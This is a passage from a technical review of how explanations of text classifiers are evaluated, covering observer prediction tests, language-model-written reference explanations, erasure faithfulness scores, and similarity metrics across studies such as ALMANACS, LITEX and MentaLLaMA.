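The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. If y is the model's probability of saying yes and q is the observer's estimate:

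KL = y log(y/q) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − q))

For example, if the model says yes with probability 0.8 and the observer estimates 0.6, the score is about 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues then tried attention weights, integrated gradients, the models' own written reasons, and similar questions that had received different answers. With these explanations, the averages were 0.09–0.10 and 0.08–0.10, so none reliably helped. In one case, the written reasons worsened the score from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about a model's awareness of its situation.

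GPT-4 might have failed to use good explanations, so Mills and colleagues also had it predict the answers of a simple artificial model with known weights. A vague but true description of that model lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. Ten people who predicted a sample of the real models' answers also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations. These checks make it more likely that the explanations were at fault, not GPT-4. But the models are now old, and Mayne and colleagues found that newer models' self-explanations do help prediction.

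### Why an observer differs from a reference writer

The observer in these tests is often a language model, but its predictions are checked against the actual answers of the model being explained. GPT-4 can therefore be wrong when it predicts a model's behaviour. By contrast, when GPT-4.1 writes the reference, an explanation loses points for disagreeing with GPT-4.1.

The price classifier labels the review "expensive and useless" positive. An observer told that the classifier relies on "expensive" would predict this label correctly, while one told that it relies on "best, great, gift" would probably predict a negative label. The true explanation therefore leads to the better prediction, even if the observer finds it absurd.

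This protection fails if the observer can predict the answers without learning anything about the model. An explanation that taught calculus would help an observer predict a model that is good at calculus, even if the explanation didn't describe how the model works. Mills and colleagues therefore avoided questions with objectively correct answers. For the same reason, a test of an accurate sentiment classifier should include reviews on which the classifier is wrong or does something unexpected.

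A poor observer can also make a good explanation look useless. *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026) asked a small language model to pick out one system's news summary from five candidates. It was right only 6.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and mostly picked the most fluent summary. Highlighting the sentences that had influenced the system's summary made little difference, and highlighting phrases lowered the score to 4.2–4.5%. With an observer this bad, the result can't show whether the highlights were faithful. The test must therefore include checking the observer on a model with known behaviour, as in *ALMANACS*.

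### Whether people can use the explanation

A high score on any of these tests doesn't mean that a person could use the explanation. A list of fifty words may do very well in an erasure test and still be no use to a moderator. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts, and they note that word scores don't show how words interact. *ALMANACS* doesn't reward short explanations either. In principle, an explanation that listed all of a model's weights would allow perfect prediction without helping the reader understand the model.

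People and language models may also benefit from different explanations. On the hiring questions in *ALMANACS*, written reasons and highlighted words helped the human observers but not GPT-4. Mills and colleagues regard their test as a fast way to screen methods but still treat studies with people as the gold standard.

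## Does agreement with the reference track what the classifier used?

If a good score against a language-model reference is evidence of faithfulness, explanations that match the reference more closely should also do better on tests of the classifier itself. A few papers score the same explanations both ways, nearly always using erasure for the classifier test, and their results conflict.

### GPT-4's rankings of short texts

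In an early case, Lu and Ma used GPT-4's rankings as the reference for film reviews, voice-assistant requests and newsgroup messages. For the requests and messages, they instructed GPT-4 to "treat yourself as a human", so the reference was meant as a guess at how a person would explain the label.

To check GPT-4's rankings, one researcher in language processing ranked the words of 74 to 86 texts per network from each of the first two datasets. The average rank correlation with GPT-4 on film reviews was 0.71 for BERT's texts and 0.77 for RoBERTa's. On requests, it was 0.86 and 0.83. These correlations are high, but they depend on one person's judgment, and Lu and Ma report no such check for the newsgroup messages.

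They then ran the same erasure tests on GPT-4's rankings as on six attribution methods, which gave the reference its own faithfulness score. The table shows the results on 20 Newsgroups. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Attention rollout combines attention weights across all of a network's layers.

| Source of the ranking | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, sufficiency | RoBERTa, comprehensiveness | RoBERTa, sufficiency |
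|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 had no information about either network, yet its rankings beat four methods that use the network's internals. On film reviews, it again did about as well as LIME and worse than Shapley values. On the voice-assistant requests, its results were only moderate.

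For a message asking where to buy voice synthesis chips, GPT-4 listed "voice", "synthesis", "chips", "time", "date" and "stamp". The message contains few other useful cues, so a classifier probably uses the same ones. This supports the argument that an accurate classifier probably uses the cues a good language model would list.

The result may not extend far beyond such messages. They averaged 24 to 29 words, because Lu and Ma kept only texts without rare words, while a later sample from the same dataset averages 143. The table has no random ranking, so we can't tell how much deleting random words would have affected BERT. Integrated gradients may also have done unusually badly here, since it did as well as SHAP in a medical study described below. The gap between GPT-4's 0.58 and the 0.89 for Shapley values suggests that BERT also relied on words GPT-4 didn't choose.

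Lu and Ma conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can be complementary. Part of their evidence is that, on film reviews and requests, GPT-4's top four words overlap by over 60% with those of Shapley values and LIME, the methods that did best on the erasure tests. The chance level of 54% was calculated from the average text length and may well be too low, because very short texts raise chance agreement more than longer ones lower it. For example, if half the reviews had five words and half had ten, the average length would be 7.5, but random lists would share (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 60% of their top four words with the reference. An overlap just above 60% is therefore very weak evidence for their conclusion.

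Lu and Ma found only weak correlations between GPT-4's whole rankings and those of all six methods. GPT-4 agreed closely with the human researcher, but not with the methods that best identified the words the classifier needed.

### The same references in a later paper

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) reports the values of these weak correlations. Lu was also first author of the earlier paper and appears to have reused its references, since the numbers of texts and the correlations with the human researcher are identical.

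The later paper tries to improve Shapley values. Estimating them means replacing some words and seeing how the classifier's output changes. The replacements can come at random from other texts or from a language model that takes the remaining words into account. Either way, a replacement may itself push the classifier towards a label. BERT labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. It gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 0.51 probability. Compared with "practice", "plot" looks like evidence for a positive label, although Lu's best ranking for this review puts it second among the words supporting the negative label.

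Lu's correction reduces the influence of replacements that point to a particular label. If p(yⱼ|x′) is the probability the classifier gives label yⱼ for the replacement x′, and there are L labels, the weight is:

weight = −Σ p(yⱼ|x′) log₂ p(yⱼ|x′) / log₂ L

The weight is 1 when the classifier finds every label equally likely and 0 when it is certain of one. The table compares the four resulting versions on BERT. Comprehensiveness is computed for the top 20% of words, and the correlation is with GPT-4's ranking.

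| Version of Shapley values | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, correlation | Requests, comprehensiveness | Requests, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements, corrected | 0.553 | 0.231 | 0.332 | 0.160 |
| Replacements in context, corrected | 0.464 | 0.161 | 0.310 | 0.140 |
| Random replacements | 0.388 | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.175 |
| Replacements in context | 0.352 | 0.071 | 0.232 | 0.213 |

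Both measures rank the four versions in the same order on film reviews, but in nearly opposite orders on requests. A developer who chose the version that agreed most with GPT-4 would have picked the best one for reviews and the worst one for requests.

The reversal may be noise. With 86 requests of about seven words each, a random ranking's average correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than some of the differences. The erasure scores also appear to come from larger sets of longer texts. But the correction raised comprehensiveness on requests by about a third, and agreement with GPT-4 didn't increase. The result was similar when Lu used the human researcher's rankings as the reference, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-4.

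One of Lu's examples shows how such a score can go wrong. For the positive review "most new movies have a bright sheen", GPT-4 and the researcher ranked the words identically: bright, sheen, most, new, movies, have, a. The version with random replacements ranked "sheen" second, while the version with replacements in context ranked it sixth, below "have". The in-context version still correlates slightly better with the reference (0.50 against 0.46), because it puts "most" and "a" closer to their reference positions. Both versions have a top-four overlap of 0.75.

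The earlier paper emphasizes that a method can be both faithful and plausible, while Lu's later paper, which seems to use the same references, emphasizes the gap between the model's inference and human understanding.

### Matching GPT-4.1 and changing the output

Joshi and colleagues tested a new attribution method, DMDIntel, on classifiers made by fine-tuning three language models: Llama with 3 billion parameters, Qwen with 4 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. As such a model reads, it produces a list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state. DMDIntel treats the hidden states from one layer as a series in time and looks for a matrix A that approximately turns each state into the next, h(t + 1) ≈ A h(t). This technique, dynamic mode decomposition, comes from fluid mechanics. The main eigenvectors of A, or modes, are the patterns that dominate how the hidden state changes. A word's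 score is the size of the change at that word along the five leading modes φᵢ:

s(t) = Σ |⟨h(t) − h(t − 1), φᵢ⟩| / ‖φᵢ‖

This formula doesn't include the classifier's output, so a word can score highly because it changes the hidden state a lot, even if that change doesn't affect the label.

Joshi and colleagues call GPT-4.1's word lists the "ground truth". To check them, two experienced annotators ranked the words of 100 texts from each dataset. The table gives the rank-biased overlap.

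| Texts | Annotator against annotator | Annotators against GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Positive reviews | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Hateful posts | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Fake titles | 0.61 | 0.60 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators almost as much as they agreed with each other, except on hateful posts. This is good evidence that its lists resemble human judgement, but not that they show what the classifiers used.

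The researchers also masked each method's top words and measured how much the classifier's accuracy dropped. The next table shows these drops alongside recall, the share of GPT-4.1's words that each method found. Principal component analysis (PCA) scores words as DMDIntel does, but uses the directions in which the hidden states vary most instead of the modes. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

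| Classifier and texts | Recall: integrated gradients | Recall: PCA | Recall: DMDIntel | Accuracy drop (%): integrated gradients | Accuracy drop (%): PCA | Accuracy drop (%): DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, negative | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama, positive | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama, hateful | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50.7 | 56.9 | 45.5 |
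| Qwen, negative | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, positive | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 19.1 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, hateful | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 57.0 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| Mistral, negative | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 26.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Mistral, positive | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Mistral, hateful | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 44.5 |

On hateful posts with Llama, DMDIntel had the highest recall of reference words, at 64% against 60% for integrated gradients. But masking the words it selected lowered accuracy by 45.5%, compared with 50.7% for integrated gradients and 56.9% for PCA. On negative reviews with Mistral, ranking the methods by accuracy drop reverses their ranking by recall.

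In other rows the two measures rank the methods identically, on positive reviews with Llama and Mistral and on hateful posts with Mistral. Leaving out ties in recall, the method with the higher recall also caused the bigger drop in 13 of the table's 24 comparisons between two methods, about what chance would give. (An appendix gives a different recall for integrated gradients on negative reviews with Mistral, which would make it 14.) The count is 8 out of 9 for positive reviews, 2 out of 8 for negative ones and 3 out of 7 for hateful posts. There are too few comparisons, several of them very close, to rule out a moderate link, but recall was a poor guide here to which method would do better in the masking test.

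In the masking test, DMDIntel comes last in four of the table's nine rows, by both accuracy and confidence, although Joshi and colleagues write that it consistently ranks first or second. They suggest that integrated gradients picks out a few toxic keywords, whereas DMDIntel finds a broader set of relevant words. That may be right, but a classifier may depend heavily on just those keywords. In an appendix, they add that finding the words on GPT-4.1's list doesn't imply that the classifier relies only on those words. This is a sensible reading of the results, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the list the ground truth for the words "responsible for a prediction".

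### How much of the recall is chance?

Longer lists may also explain much of DMDIntel's lead in recall. In one printed example, a complaint about a phone that makes a constant shrieking noise, the lists contain 21 different words between them, of which GPT-4.1 chose ten. With Llama as the classifier, DMDIntel listed every word except "buy" and "noise", both of which GPT-4.1 had chosen. It therefore found eight of the ten, while picking 19 words at random would find nine on average. SHAP listed only 12 words and found seven, against an expected 5.7, so it did better than chance but had lower recall than DMDIntel.

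The printed lists for another example, a hateful post, contain 11 different words, five of which are in the reference. With Qwen as the classifier, DMDIntel listed all 11, so its recall had to be perfect.

We can estimate the chance level for whole datasets from the length bands that Joshi and colleagues used. They divided the reviews equally among texts of 15–40, 40–70 and 70–100 tokens, and the posts and titles equally between the first two bands. The estimates below use the midpoint of each band as the text length. The lower estimate assumes that tokens are picked at random from the whole text. The higher one assumes that half the tokens are stop words or repeats and the picks avoid them. The range for each of the two methods covers all three classifiers.

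| Texts | Words kept | Chance, all tokens | Chance, avoiding stop words | Integrated gradients | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Positive reviews | 20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Hateful posts | 10 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Fake titles | 10 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.74–0.76 |

The higher estimate is the fairer comparison, since GPT-4.1 had instructions to leave out stop words, and a program can skip them without knowing anything about the classifier. By that standard, DMDIntel did about as well on reviews as a program that picks at random from the words that aren't stop words. The same is true when only the top ten words count, where the estimate is 0.44 and DMDIntel scored 0.43–0.45 on negative reviews and 0.47–0.49 on positive ones. These estimates could easily be off by 0.1, because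 the true share of stop words is unknown. On the fake titles, DMDIntel seems to be well above chance.

### When the language model can query the classifier

GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 wrote these references without access to the classifiers. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Zhou, Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4o that access. Their classifier, a version of BERT for biomedical text, predicts whether a medical study used rigorous methods. They sampled 200 studies evenly across the range of its predicted probabilities, so many were difficult to classify, and the classifier got 70.5% right.

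GPT-4o could choose tokens to mask and receive the classifier's new output. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o defined "importance" for itself. It always chose the change in the predicted probability after masking.
2. It masked every token on its own, which took about 400 queries for an average text.
3. In each of ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, with all earlier results in view.
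4. It gave each token an importance score, working through the text 20 tokens at a time.

In one version, GPT-4o received only the number of tokens. In the other, it also received the tokens and the criteria human experts use to judge rigour. The researchers masked the top-ranked tokens one after another and averaged the changes in probability. The average was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, but only 0.025 and 0.029 for the two versions of GPT-4o.

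Zhou and colleagues ruled out some simple reasons for the failure. Reversing the signs of GPT-4o's scores made the results worse, and leaving out the texts the classifier got wrong changed little. A shortage of queries wasn't the problem either, since SHAP needed only 86 maskings for a text of 512 tokens. They conclude that GPT-4o could not reliably turn masking results into importance scores.

That conclusion fits their results, but it doesn't cover language models as explainers in general. After the second step, GPT-4o already had the effect of masking each token. A few lines of code could have sorted those numbers, as the one-word deletion method in *Double Trouble* does. GPT-4o instead had to keep track of hundreds of results in its prompt and write out about 400 scores. A newer model that could run code might well avoid the problem.

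The two models had different tasks, which may explain why GPT-4 did well in Lu and Ma's test without any access, while GPT-4o did badly with access. GPT-4 used the meaning of words to pick a few informative ones from a short message, and topics usually depend on such words. GPT-4o had to calculate a score for every token in a text about 17 times as long. It apparently made little use of meaning even when it could see the words, since the two versions scored almost the same, and both treated "pilot" as evidence of rigour, contrary to the experts' criteria. The scores from the two studies aren't comparable, because Zhou and colleagues averaged over many more masking steps. But we can compare the language model with other methods on the same test within each study, and those comparisons show a large contrast.

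A smaller version of the task went better. *In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) showed GPT-4 only 16 copies of a sentence, each with some words missing, and the resulting changes in a sentiment classifier's output. GPT-4 then named the most important words. Removing up to three of them changed the output more than removing the words chosen by six gradient-based methods. On one dataset, GPT-4's words had 35% more effect than random ones, compared with 30% for LIME with the same number of copies and about 41% for LIME at its full setting. Detailed instructions in the prompt raised GPT-4's advantage over random words on Yelp reviews from about 10% to 30%.

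GPT-4 could have found many of those words from their meaning alone. But Kroeger and colleagues also tested classifiers on tables of numbers with columns labelled only A, B, C and so on, where meaning could not help. GPT-4's explanations were still about as faithful as LIME's from the same number of samples. So GPT-4 could evidently use a classifier's outputs when there were only a few. It did better when the prompt listed the changes in the numbers instead of their new values, which meant it didn't have to subtract.

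### Self-explanations, attributions and human highlights

Human references allow a similar comparison. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of explanation from language models used as classifiers. The model named the important words when asked, and an attribution method separately scored the words using the model's attention weights or gradients. The table gives the F1 against human highlights after fine-tuning on each task: e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and short biographies of medical professionals. Each explanation had as many words as the human highlight.

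| Model | e-SNLI, when asked | e-SNLI, gradients | FEVER, when asked | FEVER, gradients | Biographies, when asked | Biographies, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Random words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On e-SNLI and FEVER, the gradient method matched the human highlights better than the words the models chose when asked. On FEVER, all three models' choices matched the highlights worse than random. Fayyaz and colleagues also masked the chosen words to see whether the prediction changed, and found the models' own explanations less faithful than the attributions. So on these two datasets, the attributions broadly do better on both tests. On the biographies, the words Llama 2 and Llama 3 chose matched the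 human highlights much better than the gradient method did. If the models' own explanations are less faithful there too, the less faithful explanations agree better with the human reference.

The training runs add some support for using agreement as evidence. On FEVER, the gradient method's explanations moved closer to the human highlights as the models became more accurate, and agreement and accuracy had correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 over ten rounds of training. We would expect this if a model learns to use the words that people mark and the method detects the change. The models' own explanations didn't follow this pattern. On e-SNLI, the F1 of Llama 3's explanations fell from 0.43 to 0.30 as its accuracy rose. The gradient method's gains on FEVER were modest, from 0.01 to 0.07, but they suggest that agreement with human reasons is more informative when the explanation comes from the network's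 computation than when it is generated text.

### Explanations by the model itself and by another model

According to the privileged access hypothesis, a model can draw on information about its own computation that an outsider can't recover from its behaviour. If this lets a model explain itself much better than an outsider can, a reference written by another model leaves out important information about how the classifier worked.

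Mayne and colleagues compared how much a model's own explanations and those from other model families helped observers predict the model's answers. The table shows the prediction gains for each family, as a share of the possible improvement.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
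| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Every family's own explanations had a statistically significant advantage. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which the outsider doesn't see, but the Gemma models had an advantage without writing such reasoning. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

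However, the advantage is small. Outsiders' explanations gave observers 88–95% of the benefit, so most of it did not require access to the model.

A model's own explanation is also an unreliable reference. Depending on the model, about 6–15% of self-explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that this avoided active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Randomness in the model's answers accounts for only part of such failures. For Gemma-3-27B, explanations gave observers 35% of the possible improvement in prediction, while an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 91%.

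Li and colleagues also interpret their results on internal representations as evidence of privileged access, because models described their own representations better than other models did, even more capable ones. Explainers did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining. This matters when a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4.1 provides the reference explanations for a small BERT classifier, because the two have little in common.

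Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, training each once on data about itself and once on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a similar failure, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted that of other models.

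Both results could be right, because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues asked about internal representations, and a model may be better at interpreting its own than another model's. Karvonen and colleagues asked about behaviour, which another model can learn from examples. The outside models in their study had training data on how the target model responded to altered prompts, whereas GPT-4.1 had no such data about Joshi and colleagues' classifiers when it wrote its lists.

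## Is one model's text a fair yardstick for another's explanation?

A score against a language-model reference can mislead even when it is used only to measure plausibility. The score depends on which of several good reasons the reference gives, how both texts are worded, and whether the reference is correct. It can also depend on whether the explanation being tested comes from a model that learned from the language model that wrote the reference.

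### Several good explanations for one label

Wiegreffe and Marasović warned that a dataset with one explanation per text penalises other correct explanations. *LITEX* (2025) gives an idea of how common those are. It examines 1,002 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with three people's explanations for the same label. An annotator sorted the explanations into eight types. Six rely on the two sentences alone, for example on word meanings or on a detail the first sentence never mentions. The other two rely on outside knowledge, either facts or expectations about how people behave. On a separate sample, a second annotator chose almost the same types as the first (kappa 0.86).

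For 61% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one type. The share was 78% when the first sentence implied the second, 57% when the two contradicted each other and 48% when neither was true. The researchers split up explanations that gave two reasons, but this added only 102 to the original 3,006. Most of the variety therefore comes from different people giving different reasons.

Highlighted words can hide this variety. In one example, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One argued that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. In another example, people marked different words but gave essentially the same reason. An overlap score would count the first two annotators as agreeing and the others as disagreeing.

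The researchers gave GPT-4o the sentence pairs and labels and had it write several explanations for each. They compared each explanation with the human one it most resembled. Even so, the overlap was only 0.29 for single words, 0.12 for two-word sequences and 0.05 for three-word sequences. (The 0.29 may be a misprint, since GPT-4o had the highest overlap of three models for the longer sequences but the lowest for single words.) When the prompt described the eight types and gave an example of each, the overlaps rose to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.08. Without this guidance, GPT-4o had probably been choosing different kinds of reasons from the annotators, although the examples may also have taught it their style.

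Collecting several references for each text and counting only the best match may not be enough, since *LITEX* already does this with the human explanations and the overlaps are still low. If all the references come from one language model, they may also miss reasons that people would give. To check this, the researchers placed the explanations on a two-dimensional map, where nearby points should have similar meanings, and drew an outline around GPT-4o's points for each sentence pair. The outline enclosed all the human explanations for only 2% of pairs, and at least one for 22%.

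With the eight types in the prompt, those figures rose to 11% and 56%. About 6% of the area covered by GPT-4o's explanations still overlapped with the human area, so its explanations seem to have spread out more rather than moved closer to the human ones. Maps like this distort distances, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the results suggest that a researcher who wants varied references should ask for different kinds of reasons, not just more explanations.

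Extra references also raise the chance level, which was 56% for the GPS review without stop words. If there were three unrelated reference lists and only the best match counted, a random pick would average 68%. Real references share words, so the rise would be smaller, but researchers still need to recalculate the chance level when they add references. More references also make the test more lenient, because an explanation can match any good reason, including one the classifier didn't use.

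### How wording affects the score

In one sentence pair from *LITEX*, the first sentence describes a person working outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, which implies the second sentence, that a person is near a pile of coconuts. One annotator explained, "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts." Another gave nearly the same reason: "If the person is with the pile of coconuts on the ground ..." The third wrote, "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside", which assumes that the person is near the coconuts instead of explaining why.

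If the first explanation is the reference, the second has a ROUGE-L score of 0.37 and the third 0.52. The third scores higher because it repeats more of the reference's words in the same order.

*Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* tests whether scores of this kind agree with people's judgement. Three annotators rated explanations of why a social-media post did or didn't suggest depression or stress. ChatGPT wrote 163 of the explanations and the older InstructGPT-3 wrote 121. ChatGPT had mislabelled 42 of the posts it explained. The table shows how closely each automatic score correlated with the overall human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation. MentalRoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa trained on text about mental health.

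| Score | ChatGPT, correct label | ChatGPT, wrong label | InstructGPT-3, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.428 | −0.044 | 0.194 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 | 0.352 | 0.295 |
| BERTScore with BERT | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.315 |
| BERTScore with MentalRoBERTa | 0.260 | 0.373 | 0.373 |

BARTScore did best when ChatGPT's label was correct and worst when it was wrong. The drop is probably real, even with so few wrong labels. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.27 to 0.56 for correct labels and −0.34 to 0.26 for wrong ones. The posts with wrong labels were also longer, averaging 335 tokens against 203, which may explain part of the drop. BERTScore shows no general drop, and no score was best in all three columns. A researcher therefore can't pick the best score on one model's explanations and assume it will work on another's.

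The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. The annotators' agreement on ChatGPT's overall ratings was only fair (kappa 0.36), which limits how high any correlation with them could be.

For ChatGPT's explanations of correct labels, BARTScore also correlated more strongly with the ratings for fluency (0.59) than with those for reliability (0.40). BERTScore with RoBERTa hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones on average. The mean score was 0.834 for ChatGPT's explanations of correct labels, 0.825 for its explanations of wrong labels and 0.814 for InstructGPT-3's. Yet annotators, who rated reliability from 0 to 3, gave ChatGPT's explanations of correct labels an average above 2.7 and scored more than half of its explanations of wrong labels below 1.

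These results are indirect evidence about reference explanations, because the automatic scores seem to have compared each explanation with the original post. A reference explanation leaves out the irrelevant parts of a post, so the scores might work better if they compared explanations with one. They would still depend on wording, as the coconut example shows.

The best reply is to stop measuring similarity and have a language model rate each explanation directly. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five people rated each explanation on eight criteria. To separate good writing from good content, the researchers included 500 explanations that GPT-3.5 had polished after being told to improve only the fluency.

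GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the majority of the human ratings. The best model reached 0.84 on the criterion of which answer an explanation supports. This criterion could catch a summary that changes "best GPS" to "worst GPS", which ROUGE-L and BERTScore can easily miss. The models were much weaker at detecting unnecessary information, where none exceeded 0.54.

Brassard and colleagues still advise against replacing people completely. Two people and a language model together reached a correlation of 0.83 with the verdict of all five people, while three people reached 0.89. The researchers recommend using models during development and people for the final evaluation.

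### Comparing a word list with a summary

If a method returns a list of words and the reference is a fluent summary, comparing them requires converting one into the form of the other. The choice of conversion can affect the score more than the words do. Suppose the reference is "The reviewer calls it the best GPS so far", and the method's top five words are "best", "expensive", "great", "gps" and "little". The table shows the ROUGE-L score for each of five possible conversions.

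| Explanation after conversion | Reference | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| best, expensive, great, gps, little | Whole summary | 0.29 |
| little, gps, great, expensive, best | Whole summary | 0.14 |
| best, expensive, great, gps, little | Summary without stop words | 0.40 |
| The review is positive because of the words best, expensive, great, gps and little | Whole summary | 0.35 |
| The reviewer calls it the best GPS, great but a little expensive | Whole summary | 0.67 |

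The same five words score from 0.14 to 0.67. The fluent sentence scores highest because it happens to begin like the reference. It also adds a claim that isn't in the list, because the word "but" presents the price as a point against the product. The imagined price classifier treated "expensive" as evidence for a positive label. A language model that turned the list into prose would probably make the same mistake, since most people would read the review that way.

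Converting the summary into a word list can miss agreement in meaning. "The writer says no other GPS is as good" means almost the same as the reference, but it shares only the word "GPS" with the method's list, so the method would get no credit for "best".

*LITEX* gives some evidence that a set of words doesn't determine an explanation. In one version of the experiment, the language models first picked the important words in each sentence pair and then wrote explanations based on them. GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score against the human explanations stayed at 0.27, and Llama 3.3's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The models may have picked the wrong words, but the sweatshirt example shows that even people who pick the same words can have different reasons.

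Researchers can avoid converting between forms by asking the language model for a reference in the same form as the explanation under test. If they must convert, they should use the same procedure for every method and check whether a different procedure changes the ranking of the methods.

### When the explanation and the reference share a source

*MentaLLaMA* takes both its training data and most of its references from ChatGPT. The researchers gave ChatGPT social-media posts with their labels, plus a few expert-written explanations as examples, and had it explain each label. They used about 72,000 of these explanations to train the MentaLLaMA models, which are versions of Llama 2, and about 19,000 others as references for the test. A MentaLLaMA explanation can therefore score well partly because it sounds like ChatGPT.

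MentaLLaMA's BARTScore was much better than that of Llama 2 without fine-tuning on all ten datasets. But Llama 2 had not been trained on ChatGPT's phrasing for this task, or on the fixed format of a label followed by "Reasoning:" and an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was in the reasons and how much was in the style. Comparisons with two smaller models, T5 and BART, are fairer because those models were trained on the same ChatGPT explanations as MentaLLaMA.

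Two checks in the paper partly answer this objection. In the first, the researchers scored the models against 350 explanations written by experts, and MentaLLaMA did about as well as ChatGPT and GPT-4 on most datasets. These references are more independent, but not fully, because the examples in ChatGPT's prompts came from the same 350 explanations. As a result, MentaLLaMA's training data already reflected some of the experts' style.

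For the second check, three doctoral students in quantitative psychology rated 200 explanations each from MentaLLaMA and ChatGPT. MentaLLaMA was about as good as ChatGPT on consistency and reliability but clearly worse on "professionality", which measures whether the evidence makes sense psychologically. This weakness had barely shown up in the BARTScore results. But the comparison favours ChatGPT, because it had the correct labels when it wrote its explanations.

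In *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain security flaws in about 50,000 pieces of code. They called these explanations the ground truth and used them to train a version of CodeLlama, a language model for code. GPT-3.5 then judged samples of both its own explanations and the trained model's. Two of the researchers judged the same samples, which came from two datasets, SeVC and DiverseVul. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each judge considered accurate.

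| Explanations | Researchers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SeVC, by GPT-3.5 | 93.1 | 97.6 |
| SeVC, by the trained model | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| DiverseVul, by GPT-3.5 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| DiverseVul, by the trained model | 73.3 | 96.4 |

On DiverseVul, the researchers rated the trained model 21 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 rated the two almost equally. GPT-3.5 may have been too generous to a model that had learned to write like it, or it may have been unable to spot errors in explanations of DiverseVul's longer and more complicated code, whoever wrote them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because GPT-3.5 judged no explanations from an unrelated model. However, GPT-3.5 was slightly stricter than the researchers about the trained model's accuracy on SeVC, and stricter on both datasets about whether the explanations gave useful advice.

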